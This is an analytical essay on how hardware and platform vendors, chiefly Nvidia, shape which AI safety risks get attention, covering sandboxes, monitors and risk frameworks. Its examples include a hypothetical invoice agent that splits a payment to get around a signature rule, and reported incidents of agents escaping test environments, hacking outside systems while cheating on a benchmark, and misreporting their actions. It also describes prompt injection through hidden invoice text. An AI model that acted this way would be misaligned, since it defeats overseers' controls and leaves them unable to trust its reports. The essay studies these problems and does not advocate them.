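# How hardware and platform vendors shape which AI safety problems get attention

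## What do chip, cloud and operating-system companies sell, and why might it colour the risks they see?

Almost all artificial intelligence runs on products from a few large companies: chips that do the arithmetic, data centres where customers rent those chips, and operating systems that connect the hardware to other companies' software. A company that sells any of these is a platform vendor, or vendor for short. The best known are Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple. These companies are also active in AI safety. They publish frameworks that classify and rank the risks, give away software for testing AI systems or restricting what they do, fund university research, and send staff to the committees that write technical standards.

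Chip, cloud and operating-system companies could be drawn to the AI risks that their own products address. Car makers know a lot about road safety, but they have a history of focusing on bad drivers rather than bad cars. A vendor's list of AI risks may still be right, even if it favours the ones its products address. The questions are whether vendors mainly name such risks, whether they do so out of commercial interest or for more innocent reasons, and how this affects the division of effort between making AI models safe and making the systems around them safe.

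### Who sells what

Nvidia is the simplest case because nearly all its revenue comes from data centres. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, about 93 percent of its $115.8 billion total. Roughly three-quarters of its total revenue is gross profit. Everything else the company does, including the safety software for AI agents it released in 2026, is small compared with its data-centre business. AMD and Intel sell competing chips, and Broadcom designs custom ones for other companies.

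Microsoft sells a wider range of products. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) puts its revenue for the quarter to the end of September at $92.28 billion, including $63.9 billion from cloud services, of which $33.17 billion came from Azure, its computing rental business. Revenue from Windows licences to PC makers and from devices fell by 22 percent. Cloud services now bring in most of the revenue of a company that most people associate with an operating system. Its largest reporting segment, with $76.8 billion of revenue, is called "Agents and Infra". An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools rather than only producing text, as a plain chatbot does.

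Amazon rents out computing through Amazon Web Services and designs some of the chips in it. Apple sells phones and computers with its own chips and operating systems inside, and rents almost no computing to other businesses, which makes it a useful comparison. Google does nearly everything. It has a cloud, the Android operating system and its own AI chips, and it also trains the Gemini models, which makes it a frontier lab as well as a vendor. (A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are the others that come up most.)

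Google is the extreme case of an industry-wide overlap. Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia also train models, though their businesses don't depend on them in the same way. Vendors also own stakes in AI labs, and Nvidia has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in nine months of 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same months a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026). It has also guaranteed $118 billion of other parties' credit, most of it for a data-centre project in Ohio that will house Nvidia equipment. Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show similar financial ties to its suppliers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on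 revenue targets, Amazon caps its stake at 12 percent, and $42 billion of Broadcom notes cover the rent on Anthropic's chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the lab's total commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

A lab can therefore be a vendor's customer, investment and competitor at once. This complicates any argument from commercial interest, because it is not obvious which interest a vendor has. Nvidia's shareholdings brought it $1.8 billion in net gains in a quarter when it sold $115.8 billion of products. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI brought in $207 million, out of a net income of $36.63 billion. Judging by these figures, vendors are still mainly sellers of computing, and their stakes matter more for the demand they create than for what they earn. James Kisner, an equity analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said the cynical reading is that Nvidia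 is paying people to buy its chips. He also pointed out that the company is "double exposed". If AI spending falls, both its sales and the value of its shareholdings fall.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia does not own the company yet, although TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) stated that month that it "now owns" Hugging Face. Three months after the announcement, the two sides were aiming to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, as Stan wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's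 $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

More than 18 million developers use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, and Nvidia has released more than 500 models there. The company promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia chips. Even if it keeps that promise, as it may well do, Nvidia would still own the site where researchers find most open models, along with many of the tools for testing them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a wider push from chips into the software and development tools that AI builders rely on.

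### The layers of an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. When an invoice comes by email, the agent reads it, looks for a matching purchase order, checks that the goods arrived, and instructs the bank to pay. This process uses six layers of technology.

1. The chip does the computation. Some chips can also keep data encrypted and isolated while they process it, a feature that goes by the name of confidential computing, so that even the staff of the data centre can't read the firm's bank details.
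2. The cloud company rents the firm the machine and keeps track of which people and programs may log in to it.
3. The operating system on that machine keeps programs apart. It can stop the agent's program from opening the payroll files.
4. The runtime is the software environment in which the agent runs, and it settles what the agent may reach: this mailbox, that payment tool, and no payment above $10,000 without a human signature.
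5. Guardrails are filters, often small AI models themselves, that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. One might hold back an email with a password in it.
6. The model reads the invoice and picks the next step.

Vendors sell the bottom three layers and increasingly supply the runtime and the guardrails as well. What a lab mainly sells is the model.

The agent might mistake a payment reminder for a new bill and pay a supplier twice. Or a fraudster might hide white text on an invoice's white background, instructing the agent to send this month's payments to a new account, an attack known as prompt injection. AI safety researchers are most interested in a third kind of case. The firm's finance manager has told the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, but a $27,000 invoice needs a signature from someone who is on holiday. The agent splits it into three payments of $9,000,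 each within its permissions, and sends them. It has read every document correctly, and nobody has attacked the system.

One response to that is model-level safety, which is work on what a model tends to do: its training, goals, internal workings and tests of its behaviour. Somebody doing this work would want to know why the model treated the signature rule as an obstacle, whether it does the same with other rules, and whether more training would remove the tendency or only teach the model to hide it. Another response is system-level safety, which is work on the software and hardware around a model: permissions, isolation, filters, monitoring and logs. Somebody doing that work would add a runtime rule that totals all payments to one supplier over a week.

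The rule takes an afternoon to write, and it works whatever the model's reasons were and on the next model too. But it stops only this trick. Changing the model's tendencies could prevent tricks that nobody has thought of, in every firm that uses the model, if anyone could be sure that the change had worked. Researchers disagree about which kind of work deserves more effort, and about whether safety belongs to the model or to the system around it. Different people pay for the two remedies, and vendors already sell the first kind.

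The older engineering discipline of system safety treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations. A system-safety engineer looking at the split payment would ask about the Friday deadline and why only one person could sign. When vendors speak of "system-level" protection, they usually mean only the software and hardware.

### Safety and security

A separate distinction concerns intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attack. Its example is a message from Alice to Bob. If the danger is noise on the line, Alice can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can check whether it still matches. A checksum doesn't protect against an eavesdropper, Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new one. To guard against Eve,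 Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two dangers call for different tools, and people who know one set often don't know the other.

By these definitions, the double payment and the split payment are safety failures, and the hidden text is a security failure. Lin and colleagues stress that the two kinds overlap. A break-in can cause an accident, and a model that accepts whatever it reads (a safety flaw) is easy for a fraudster to exploit. Safety and security work can each be done at the level of the model or the system. Training a model to ignore instructions inside invoices is model-level work against an attack, while a cap on payments is system-level work that limits the damage from both mistakes and fraud.

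Vendors have worked on security for decades, so it matters how broadly "safety" is defined. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment backed by about thirty governments, counts malicious use as a safety problem. Under that definition, a company that sells access control can truthfully market it as "AI safety". Many safety researchers prefer this definition, so it isn't a vendors' trick. But it means that how often a vendor's documents mention safety is a poor guide to which problems the vendor is working on.

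A recent incident fits neither definition well. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models broke out of the lab's closed test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's live systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. For Hugging Face this was an ordinary break-in, while for OpenAI it was an unintended harm from its own product. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminals, states and insiders as the adversaries in AI security, and a model trying to raise its test score is none of these. The incident could reasonably be treated as a security problem, which calls for stronger containment, or as a safety problem, which calls for finding out why the models broke out. A company that sells containment has a reason to prefer the first reading.

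### How a product could shape attention

A company's products can affect which dangers people worry about without anyone lying. Social scientists have described several ways this can happen, though not with AI in mind.

The communication scholar Robert Entman, in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993), defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them prominent in a text. On Entman's account, a full frame contains a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Entman's example was American news in the Cold War. The problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were atheist aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A reader who accepts the problem and the cause needs little persuading about the remedy.

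The scheme fits an interview that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave in September 2026. If labs really have no way to contain their experiments, Huang said in remarks quoted by TechSpot, "we have to shut the labs down". He also said that companies are free not to launch a product they think unsafe, and that existing laws are enough to deal with those that do harm. In this frame, the problem is an experiment that escapes, the cause is a lab's failure to contain it, the lab is to blame, and the remedies are containment and existing law. The frame leaves out the chips that the experiment ran on. Huang may be right about all of this, since a frame can be accurate, but it still directs attention to the lab. Someone who started from the amount of computing a lab can buy would arrive at different remedies.

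*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, describes decisions as more haphazard than noticing a problem and then looking for a solution. In some organisations, universities above all, problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arise independently, and they are matched largely by what happens to be around at the same time. "A solution is somebody's product", the paper says, and it gives the example of a computer for managing payroll, which it calls "an answer actively looking for a question". Confidential computing has some of this character. Chip makers developed it to keep customers' data private, well before many firms ran AI agents, so it was already available when firms began to worry about agents. This pattern can be tested for without guessing at motives, by checking whether a remedy is older than the problem it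 now answers. If it is, somebody went looking for the problem, or was at least very ready to meet it.

Framing and stray solutions concern what a company says, but Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz studied issues that never come up. Political scientists of the time measured power by who won open disputes. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that a group can also use its power to confine public debate to matters that don't threaten it, so that disputes over other matters never arise. This is the strong form of agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems get attention rather than which answers win. It is hard to study because it requires observing something that didn't happen. Matthew Crenson made the best-known attempt in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in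 1949, but Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, didn't pass one until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to lobby, because officials guessed how it would react and left the matter alone. The same method can be used for AI, by comparing vendors with labs and with vendors of different products to find issues that some raise and others don't.

Scott Frickel and colleagues applied the same idea to research in *Undone Science* (2010). Undone science is research that goes unfunded or unfinished although some group outside the funding system thinks it worth doing. Funders with money and a clear question get answers to that question, and the work produces datasets and methods that make further results easier. A field can therefore become lopsided without anyone planning it or suppressing other work. A vendor that gives researchers free chips and a test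 suite for agent permissions will get research on agent permissions. Funding doesn't explain every gap, however. Every field leaves most things undone, often because nobody knows how to do them, and parts of model-level safety are like that.

The remaining mechanism is an economic reason for a company to give safety software away. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. In the essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky advised software companies to make the complements of their products as cheap as they can.

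A toy calculation shows how it works, with invented numbers. Let the number of firms that buy an invoice agent be

Q = 100 − (c + m + s),

where c is what a firm pays for computing, m what it pays for the model and s what it pays for safety software. With c = 40, m = 20 and s = 10, thirty firms buy, and the vendor that sells the computing takes 30 × 40 = 1,200. Suppose the vendor now writes its own safety software and gives it away. The price s drops to zero, forty firms buy, and the vendor takes 1,600. It has gained 400 by giving away something whose sellers were earning only 300 between them. Free models would be better still. With m = 0 and s back at 10, fifty firms buy and the vendor takes 2,000.

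Giving away safety tools is good business for a vendor, and the tools are still useful to the firm that receives them. We can guess from this incentive which safety tools will be free. A vendor gains by giving away a tool that removes a buyer's reason for hesitating, because the buyer then buys more computing. A finding that agents shouldn't yet pay invoices at all would reduce computing sales, so a vendor has no commercial reason to fund the research behind it.

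### Three explanations and what they predict

If vendors do turn out to name the risks that their products address, commercial interest is one explanation. There are at least two others.

Expertise and recent events could also explain which risks vendors emphasize. Companies write about what they know. An operating-system maker has spent decades keeping one program from reading another's files, so its engineers naturally see an agent as an untrusted program. They would see it that way even if they had no product to sell. Vendors may also talk about runaway agents because there have been real cases. The Hugging Face break-in would have made containment a higher priority for anyone.

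The three explanations differ in what they lead one to expect.

| | Commercial interest | Expertise | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that a vendor names | Those that its products reduce, or that put buyers off | Those that resemble problems its engineers already solve | Those behind the latest incidents |
| Risks that it omits | Those whose remedy would be fewer chips, slower training or liability for the platform | Those outside its trade, whatever the remedy would cost | Those that have not yet done visible harm |
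| When it speaks | At product launches, and while lawmakers are drafting | Steadily, sometimes before it has anything to sell | Soon after an incident, along with everyone else |
| Remedies that it opposes | Those that cut its sales, even ones it could easily build | Those that its engineers think won't work, including some that would earn it money | Few just after an incident, more as memories fade |

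The most common observation, a vendor warning about a risk and selling a product to address it, is almost useless for choosing between the three explanations because all of them predict it. Companies sell what they are good at, so their commercial interest and expertise usually lead them to the same risks, and an incident that alarms customers also creates a market. Only evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another can help, and there isn't much of it.

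Compute governance is public policy that acts on AI through the chips and data centres it needs, for instance by requiring that chips be able to report their location. The company that designed a chip knows best what it can report. Chip makers should therefore offer many ideas if expertise drives what vendors say, but be quiet or hostile if commercial interest does, since the policy can only complicate their sales. A technical objection from a chip maker is harder to interpret, because either expertise or interest could explain it.

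Ignorance doesn't easily explain vendors' silence about model-level risks, because they train models as well as making hardware, and they employ people who study how models behave. Someone who thinks expertise explains which risks vendors see could reply that the people who write a company's risk framework work alongside the security team and may never meet the model researchers. That is plausible for companies of this size, and readers can check it from the names on the documents.

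Dates can help test the explanation that companies are responding to events. A security product takes months to build, so one that ships a week after an incident was already under way, even if the incident shaped the announcement. It also helps to compare how companies respond to the same incident. The events explanation is stronger if Apple, which rents out almost no computing, draws the same lesson as Microsoft and Nvidia, and weaker if each company's lesson matches what it sells.

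The July break-in can explain why containment was widely discussed that month, but not why Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite lessons from it. Axios presents it as a test of an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that powerful open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) are dangerous because nobody can revoke or update them after release. But the models that got out were OpenAI's own, and when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, the closed commercial models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. This allowed Nvidia to present the break-in as a case for open models as a means of defence.

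The same suspicion should apply to frontier labs, which have the opposite interest. In the toy calculation they earn m, so they want cheap computing and expensive models, and a free open-weight model is a substitute for what they sell. A lab benefits if customers believe that safety comes from careful training by experts who keep the weights to themselves. Amodei's argument about open weights may be correct, but it also protects Anthropic's prices. Labs don't always benefit from talk of model-level danger, though. A company about to sell shares has reasons to sound ordinary, and on Mowshowitz's reading, the document that Anthropic wrote for investors mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment, the problem of giving a model the goals its makers intend, mostly as a routine matter.

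The summer 2026 industry letter supporting open-weight models offers a small test of how well commercial interest predicts a company's position. Axios suggests that how a company makes money can help predict where it stands, since chip sellers benefit from having more models around, while labs live by selling access to closed ones. Nvidia and Microsoft signed and Anthropic didn't, as this would predict. Google also signed, but it sells both computing and closed models, so either choice could be argued to fit its interests. OpenAI signed too, contrary to the prediction. Perhaps it didn't want to stand alone with Anthropic against everyone else, but one could have found a commercial motive just as easily if it had refused, so explaining its choice afterwards doesn't show that its interests predicted it.

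## How do chip makers describe AI risk?

In August 2025, Nvidia's public description of AI risk was mainly about what people might do with a powerful model, and one of the remedies was to give models less autonomy. By October 2026, it was mainly about agents that exceed their permissions, and the remedy was to run them inside Nvidia's software on Nvidia's chips. In those fourteen months, agents became common, some of them broke into other organisations' systems, and Nvidia released products to restrain them. Any of these could explain the change, so this section covers Nvidia's statements in chronological order.

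### The 2025 risk assessment

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia grades the dangers of its own models. It defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. According to the paper, Nvidia isn't developing any, so the document is partly a plan for later.

Each model is scored from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and its risk grade is the highest of the three scores. Software that counts stock in a shop gets a low grade, but it would get a higher one if it were used to look for instruments in an operating theatre. Frontier models and agents that act without their user's approval get a 5 whatever their use. A model graded 5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

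Engineers then score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms ranges from 0.5 to 2. Hazards that are hard to detect or predict get high numbers on those terms. A harm that is likely, permanent, sudden, hidden and random gets the maximum score, 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

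The formula has no term for how many people get hurt. A sudden, permanent injury to one person can score the same as that injury to a million people, which is a strange property in a document about frontier AI. Simkin and colleagues don't set much store by the exact numbers, which they consider useful mainly for comparing products. (Their sample entry, on disinformation, has a score of 49, which the formula can't produce. The nearest possible score is 48.)

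Much of the method seems to come from car safety. Engineers following the document specify an "operational design domain", a term makers of self-driving systems use for the conditions in which a car is supposed to work. Nvidia sells computers for such cars. This is consistent with the expertise explanation, since people who know how to certify a car's vision system tried the same approach on a chatbot. They also saw a limit of the approach, saying that frontier models are hard to assess because their uses are so open-ended.

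Simkin and colleagues name four hazards for frontier models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public, and discrimination at scale. They cite OpenAI's work on frontier risk alongside the list. The list doesn't include models that pursue their own aims, but some of the remedies would also help against them. These include keeping a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions, restricting functions such as "self-assigning new sub-goals or executing long-horizon tasks", and, as a last resort, having Nvidia delete the model.

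Those remedies are awkward for a company that sells computing, because an agent that works for hours uses far more of it than a chatbot that answers and stops. Simkin and colleagues also think use, capability and autonomy are a better guide to risk than compute thresholds, which are rules that single out models by the amount of computing used to train them. That view fits a chip maker's commercial interest better, because a chip maker would rather avoid regulation based on computing. But plenty of researchers with nothing to sell also doubt thresholds, so the view is weak evidence of commercial influence.

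In 2025 Nvidia's advice still included changing the model. The risk assessment covers filtering training data. Nvidia's recipe for agent builders, apparently written the same summer, is to test an open-weight model, train it further on safety data, and only then add filters from NeMo Guardrails, one of Nvidia's free toolkits.

### OpenShell, March 2026

Nvidia previewed OpenShell, a free runtime for agents, at its developer conference in March 2026. The launch post described "claws", agents such as OpenClaw that keep working after their owner has closed the laptop, write new tools for themselves and start other agents to help. Nvidia argued that people want a claw to be safe, capable and autonomous, but that existing software reliably delivers only two of these at once. Without access to files and tools, an agent can't finish the job. If it has to ask before each step, its owner has to keep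 watching it. If it has full access and doesn't have to ask, the only restraints on it are inside the process they are supposed to restrain.

OpenShell puts the restraints outside the agent. Nvidia's *OpenShell* explains that each agent runs in its own closed compartment, or sandbox, and a separate program called a supervisor checks the agent's requests to the outside against a policy. Nvidia compares this to a web browser, which keeps the pages in different tabs apart. Access is off by default. The supervisor also holds the real passwords, so the agent can use a service without having its password. Another component uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a policy stay within limits the operator has set. If they don't, it finds a specific action that would exceed them.

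The firm with the invoice agent could use this to let the agent read purchase orders but not change them, even if both go through the same software. In the launch post, Nvidia warns of hidden instructions that lead to a leaked password, add-on skills that nobody has reviewed, and helper agents that inherit permissions they were never meant to have. Most of these are security problems, and Nvidia places their solution outside the model. In another post, it describes OpenShell as adding security "in the environment, rather than the model or application layer".

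The launch post omits the earlier advice to restrict long tasks and self-assigned goals. Nvidia now had a way to make agents that do these things more acceptable to buyers, and the post gives no indication that Nvidia's engineers had found the old advice mistaken. This is slight evidence that the company left the advice out for commercial reasons. But companies and hobbyists were already running OpenClaw, and telling them to stop would probably have had little effect, so one could reasonably prefer to offer them a sandbox they would use.

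OpenShell also has a privacy router, which uses open-weight models to keep sensitive material on the user's machine and sends work to outside models such as Claude or GPT only when the policy allows it. This improves privacy, but it also gives users a reason to own a machine that can run open-weight models, and the post suggests several Nvidia machines.

### The summer incidents

The events of the summer can explain why many more people began to care about software like OpenShell, but not why Nvidia built it, since it already existed four months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

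OpenAI's models also breached an Australian government system and tried to get into dozens of US government and university websites, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had got out of a supposedly isolated test environment. Meta disclosed that its AI systems had hacked into other organisations on their own, according to ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported agents operating outside their intended boundaries. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, according to a colleague's sources cited in Bomey's *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*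 (2026). Most of these episodes were presumably much less dramatic.

*Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, published in August, is Nvidia's most careful statement about agents. It divides safeguards into behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries to do, and infrastructure controls, which limit what it can do. Behavioural controls include prompts, safety training and the logic of the harness, the program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop to work in. Infrastructure controls include sandboxes and permissions. Nvidia concludes that both kinds are necessary but that only infrastructure controls are "authoritative".

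The argument for this is good. A behavioural control is only as reliable as the prediction of the model's behaviour behind it, and those predictions go out of date when a better model arrives. Developers can also rewrite a harness, and some harnesses are designed to be rewritten, so a harness is a poor place to enforce a guarantee. A permission check outside the agent always gives the same result for the same policy and circumstances, and the agent can't choose whether to obey it. Engineers should treat everything above that boundary as untrusted, since it "may be mistaken, compromised, or adversarial". Nvidia points out that the principles are decades old, and an experienced security engineer with no commercial stake would probably object to very little of this.

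But "authoritative" here means only that infrastructure makes the final decision about access, not that it determines whether the outcome is good. The invoice agent had permission to make each of its three split payments, so a runtime would have approved them all unless somebody had written a rule about totals. Without that rule, only the model's own tendency to follow the signature rule would prevent the split payment.

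Nvidia's post describes the limits of infrastructure enforcement more clearly than many companies do in their marketing. It concedes that such enforcement is "not infallible", that a policy can be wrong, and that the effects of an approved action can remain uncertain. It also tells vendors to state which paths their controls cover, which assumptions they rely on and what they leave out.

Nvidia adds that the labs were running their agents with reduced model safeguards in the summer's incidents, so the incidents show little about how well those safeguards work when they are switched on. Isolation, which is an infrastructure control, certainly failed. Nvidia takes this as a reason to buy better containment. A sceptic could take it as a warning against relying on containment at all, since agents escaped even when some of the world's best-funded engineers tried to contain them. Both readings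 fit the facts, but Nvidia has a sandbox of its own and therefore an interest in the first.

### Jensen Huang's engineering argument

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the company's case more bluntly in September, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a coordinated slowdown. *Nvidia unveils tools to keep rogue AI agents in check* (Nashrulla, 2026) calls him "a notable exception" among technology leaders. In an interview on 18 September, he urged companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" and put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026).

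Some weeks earlier, Huang had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, observes that this was close to what supporters of a slowdown want, and that his new position is the opposite. Dina also objects that 0% leaves no room for uncertainty, while the labs publish risk estimates and danger thresholds because they are uncertain.

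Huang gave the journalist Ezra Klein a fuller version a few days later. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said the Hugging Face break-in had exposed two engineering problems. One was containment, because testers should have isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, which he described as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He therefore advised labs not to ship what isn't ready, and to close if they can't contain their experiments. He saw no need for new arrangements that would let labs slow down together, because he thought existing law was enough.

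There are good reasons to support this view. Engineers in other industries test their products before selling them, and a car maker can't excuse unsafe brakes by saying that brakes are hard to make. Huang also supported outside safety auditors, which some companies would rather avoid.

However, Huang defines alignment much more narrowly than usual, as telling an agent what is off limits, a problem that a well-written policy solves. Alignment researchers mostly worry about a model that breaks rules it has been given, or follows them only while it is being observed. The invoice agent, for example, knew about the signature rule. Huang's definition lets him include alignment in his list of problems while leaving out the part that his products can't address.

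"Don't ship" also doesn't cover what happens before release, such as when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a test. Huang's other rule, that labs must contain their experiments or close, covers such cases, but somebody has to decide that a lab has failed to contain them. Klein doubted that labs would rule against themselves, and cited a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees who say that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Huang rejected the premise and said that nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products. That may be true of release dates, but the employees are complaining about the overall pace of development.

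Klein also asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who puts the chance of AI destroying society at 10 percent. Huang called such talk irresponsible and recalled that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists. The forecast behind that advice turned out badly, which is a reason to be careful with Hinton's numbers and at least as good a reason to be careful with a forecast of zero.

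Huang's comments on testing are the part of the interview that bears most directly on Nvidia's commercial interest. He said that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification and 20 percent into design, while most labs put 80 percent into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip, and he thinks the computing they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. Suppose a lab now uses 80 units of computing for capability and 20 for evaluation. If it only swapped the two, evaluation would grow fourfold and Nvidia would sell no more chips. If evaluation grew tenfold, to 200 units, and made up 80 percent of the total, the total would rise from 100 to 250. This is only a rough guide, because Huang was speaking of effort and not just computing, but it shows why a chip maker can sincerely favour far more safety testing, even though it would lose sales if labs pursued safety by training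 less.

### The Open Agent Safety Platform

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI said it would pause the training of its most capable models. The following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform. Nvidia almost certainly didn't plan the launch around OpenAI's announcement, but the timing made it unusually clear that Nvidia was offering a way to deal with escaping agents that would, in the words of The Straits Times, prevent breaches "without curbing AI development".

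The platform combines OpenShell with a new product called Sentry. OpenShell can run on Nvidia's Vera processors and sets the rules for what agents may access. Sentry monitors the agents from a different chip, BlueField, which handles networking and security tasks for a server's main processor. If an agent tries to leave its boundaries, Sentry is supposed to isolate it "in milliseconds". Running Sentry on separate hardware is sensible because a problem on the main machine doesn't automatically affect it.

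Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters that "from what we know" the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if frontier labs had been using it early on to evaluate their models. This claim is hard to check. Sentry was a new product, so the labs could not have been using the full platform in July. OpenAI believed that its test environment was closed, and a platform like Nvidia's would have helped only if its policies and monitoring covered whatever OpenAI had missed. Boitano may well be right that another independent layer would have caught the agents, but that is a reason to have more than one layer, regardless of who makes them.

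It is also unclear whether the labs will use the platform now. Boitano declined to comment on plans at OpenAI or Anthropic and referred reporters to the companies. Nvidia said more than 100 organisations were using the platform at launch, including Microsoft, Perplexity, Accenture and JPMorgan Chase, ABC News reports. That count doesn't distinguish between organisations that run all their agents on the platform and those that have tried OpenShell on a few. Most of the named companies are also customers for agents, whereas the July breach happened in a frontier lab's test environment.

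The claim that Sentry isolates an agent in milliseconds also comes from Nvidia. Speed is easier to establish, but it matters less than how well Sentry recognises an agent that needs isolating. Buyers would want to know what share of dangerous actions it catches and how often it stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong, but neither The Straits Times nor ABC News reports either figure from the briefing.

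Reports differ on how open the platform is. The Straits Times describes both parts as open-source software, while ABC News uses the term only for OpenShell and adds that developers can extend it to run on computing platforms from Arm and Intel. Either way, the free software works best with hardware that the customer has to buy, as one would expect from the economics of complements.

In October Nvidia made the link to its hardware explicit with a reference architecture, a blueprint for companies that want to build the whole system. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Huang as saying, "Agents can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". All three are Nvidia product lines. Nvidia also says running Sentry on BlueField can raise the number of agents a system handles by up to 20 percent, so customers can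 justify the safety chip for its efficiency alone.

Monitoring also needs chips. Brad Gastwirth, a market researcher whom Bomey quotes, points out that security agents running alongside ordinary ones create computing work "that did not previously exist". This commercial benefit doesn't make the architecture a bad idea, since seat belts were also profitable for the companies that made them.

The hardware is older than the problem it now addresses, so it meets the test drawn from the garbage-can model. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) lists BlueField, confidential computing and other security products that Nvidia has had for years, mostly as foundations for other companies' security software. Kerravala, an industry analyst, had been urging Nvidia to say more about security and welcomes the change. The hardware's age supports the expertise explanation as much as the commercial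 one, because the people who had built those products were the obvious ones to ask.

### What the account names and what it omits

The emphasis of Nvidia's account has moved a long way from the four frontier hazards of 2025.

| Risk | Among the 2025 frontier hazards | In the 2026 material on agents | What Nvidia offers against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No | Tests and filters |
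| Manipulation and disinformation | Yes | No | Filters, usage limits, watermarks |
| Discrimination at scale | Yes | No | Bias tests |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, as something that agents did by themselves | Tests, OpenShell and Sentry |
| Hidden instructions, stolen passwords, excessive permissions | No | Yes | OpenShell |
| Agents that leave their test environment | No | Yes | OpenShell and Sentry |
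| Models that hide what they are doing | No | Briefly | Records that the agent can't alter |
| Labs that move too fast because rivals do | No | No | Nothing |
| Reliance on one supplier's chips and software | No | No | Nothing |

Nvidia offers products for all four of the 2025 hazards, so a lack of products can't explain why three of them don't appear in the 2026 material. Part of the reason is genre, since a post about sandboxes for developers isn't the place to discuss bias, and Nvidia hasn't withdrawn the risk assessment. The audience has also changed. A bank considering agents worries that they will leak passwords or access the wrong system, and worries much less that they will help somebody build a weapon. The 2026 material concentrates on the dangers that make buyers hesitate, as we would expect if commercial interest shaped it.

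The row about hidden behaviour shows the division between models and systems most clearly. At the September launch, Nvidia said that some of the summer's agents had "even misreported what they did". Its answer is to keep records outside the agent's reach, so that a false report matters less. This is a sound precaution, but it leaves open why the model gave a false report and whether it would do so where nobody keeps records. Nvidia's researchers could study these questions, though the company's public account of what makes agents safe doesn't include them.

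There is some evidence that relying on one supplier is risky. Security researchers found a critical flaw in Nvidia's container software in 2025, and Kerravala notes that when one company's code runs under nearly every AI workload, a flaw in it becomes a risk for the whole industry. Customers who get their processors, runtime and guard from the same company have to trust it for all three. A neutral author would probably include this risk, though one wouldn't expect Nvidia to put it on its own list.

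### Intel, AMD and Arm

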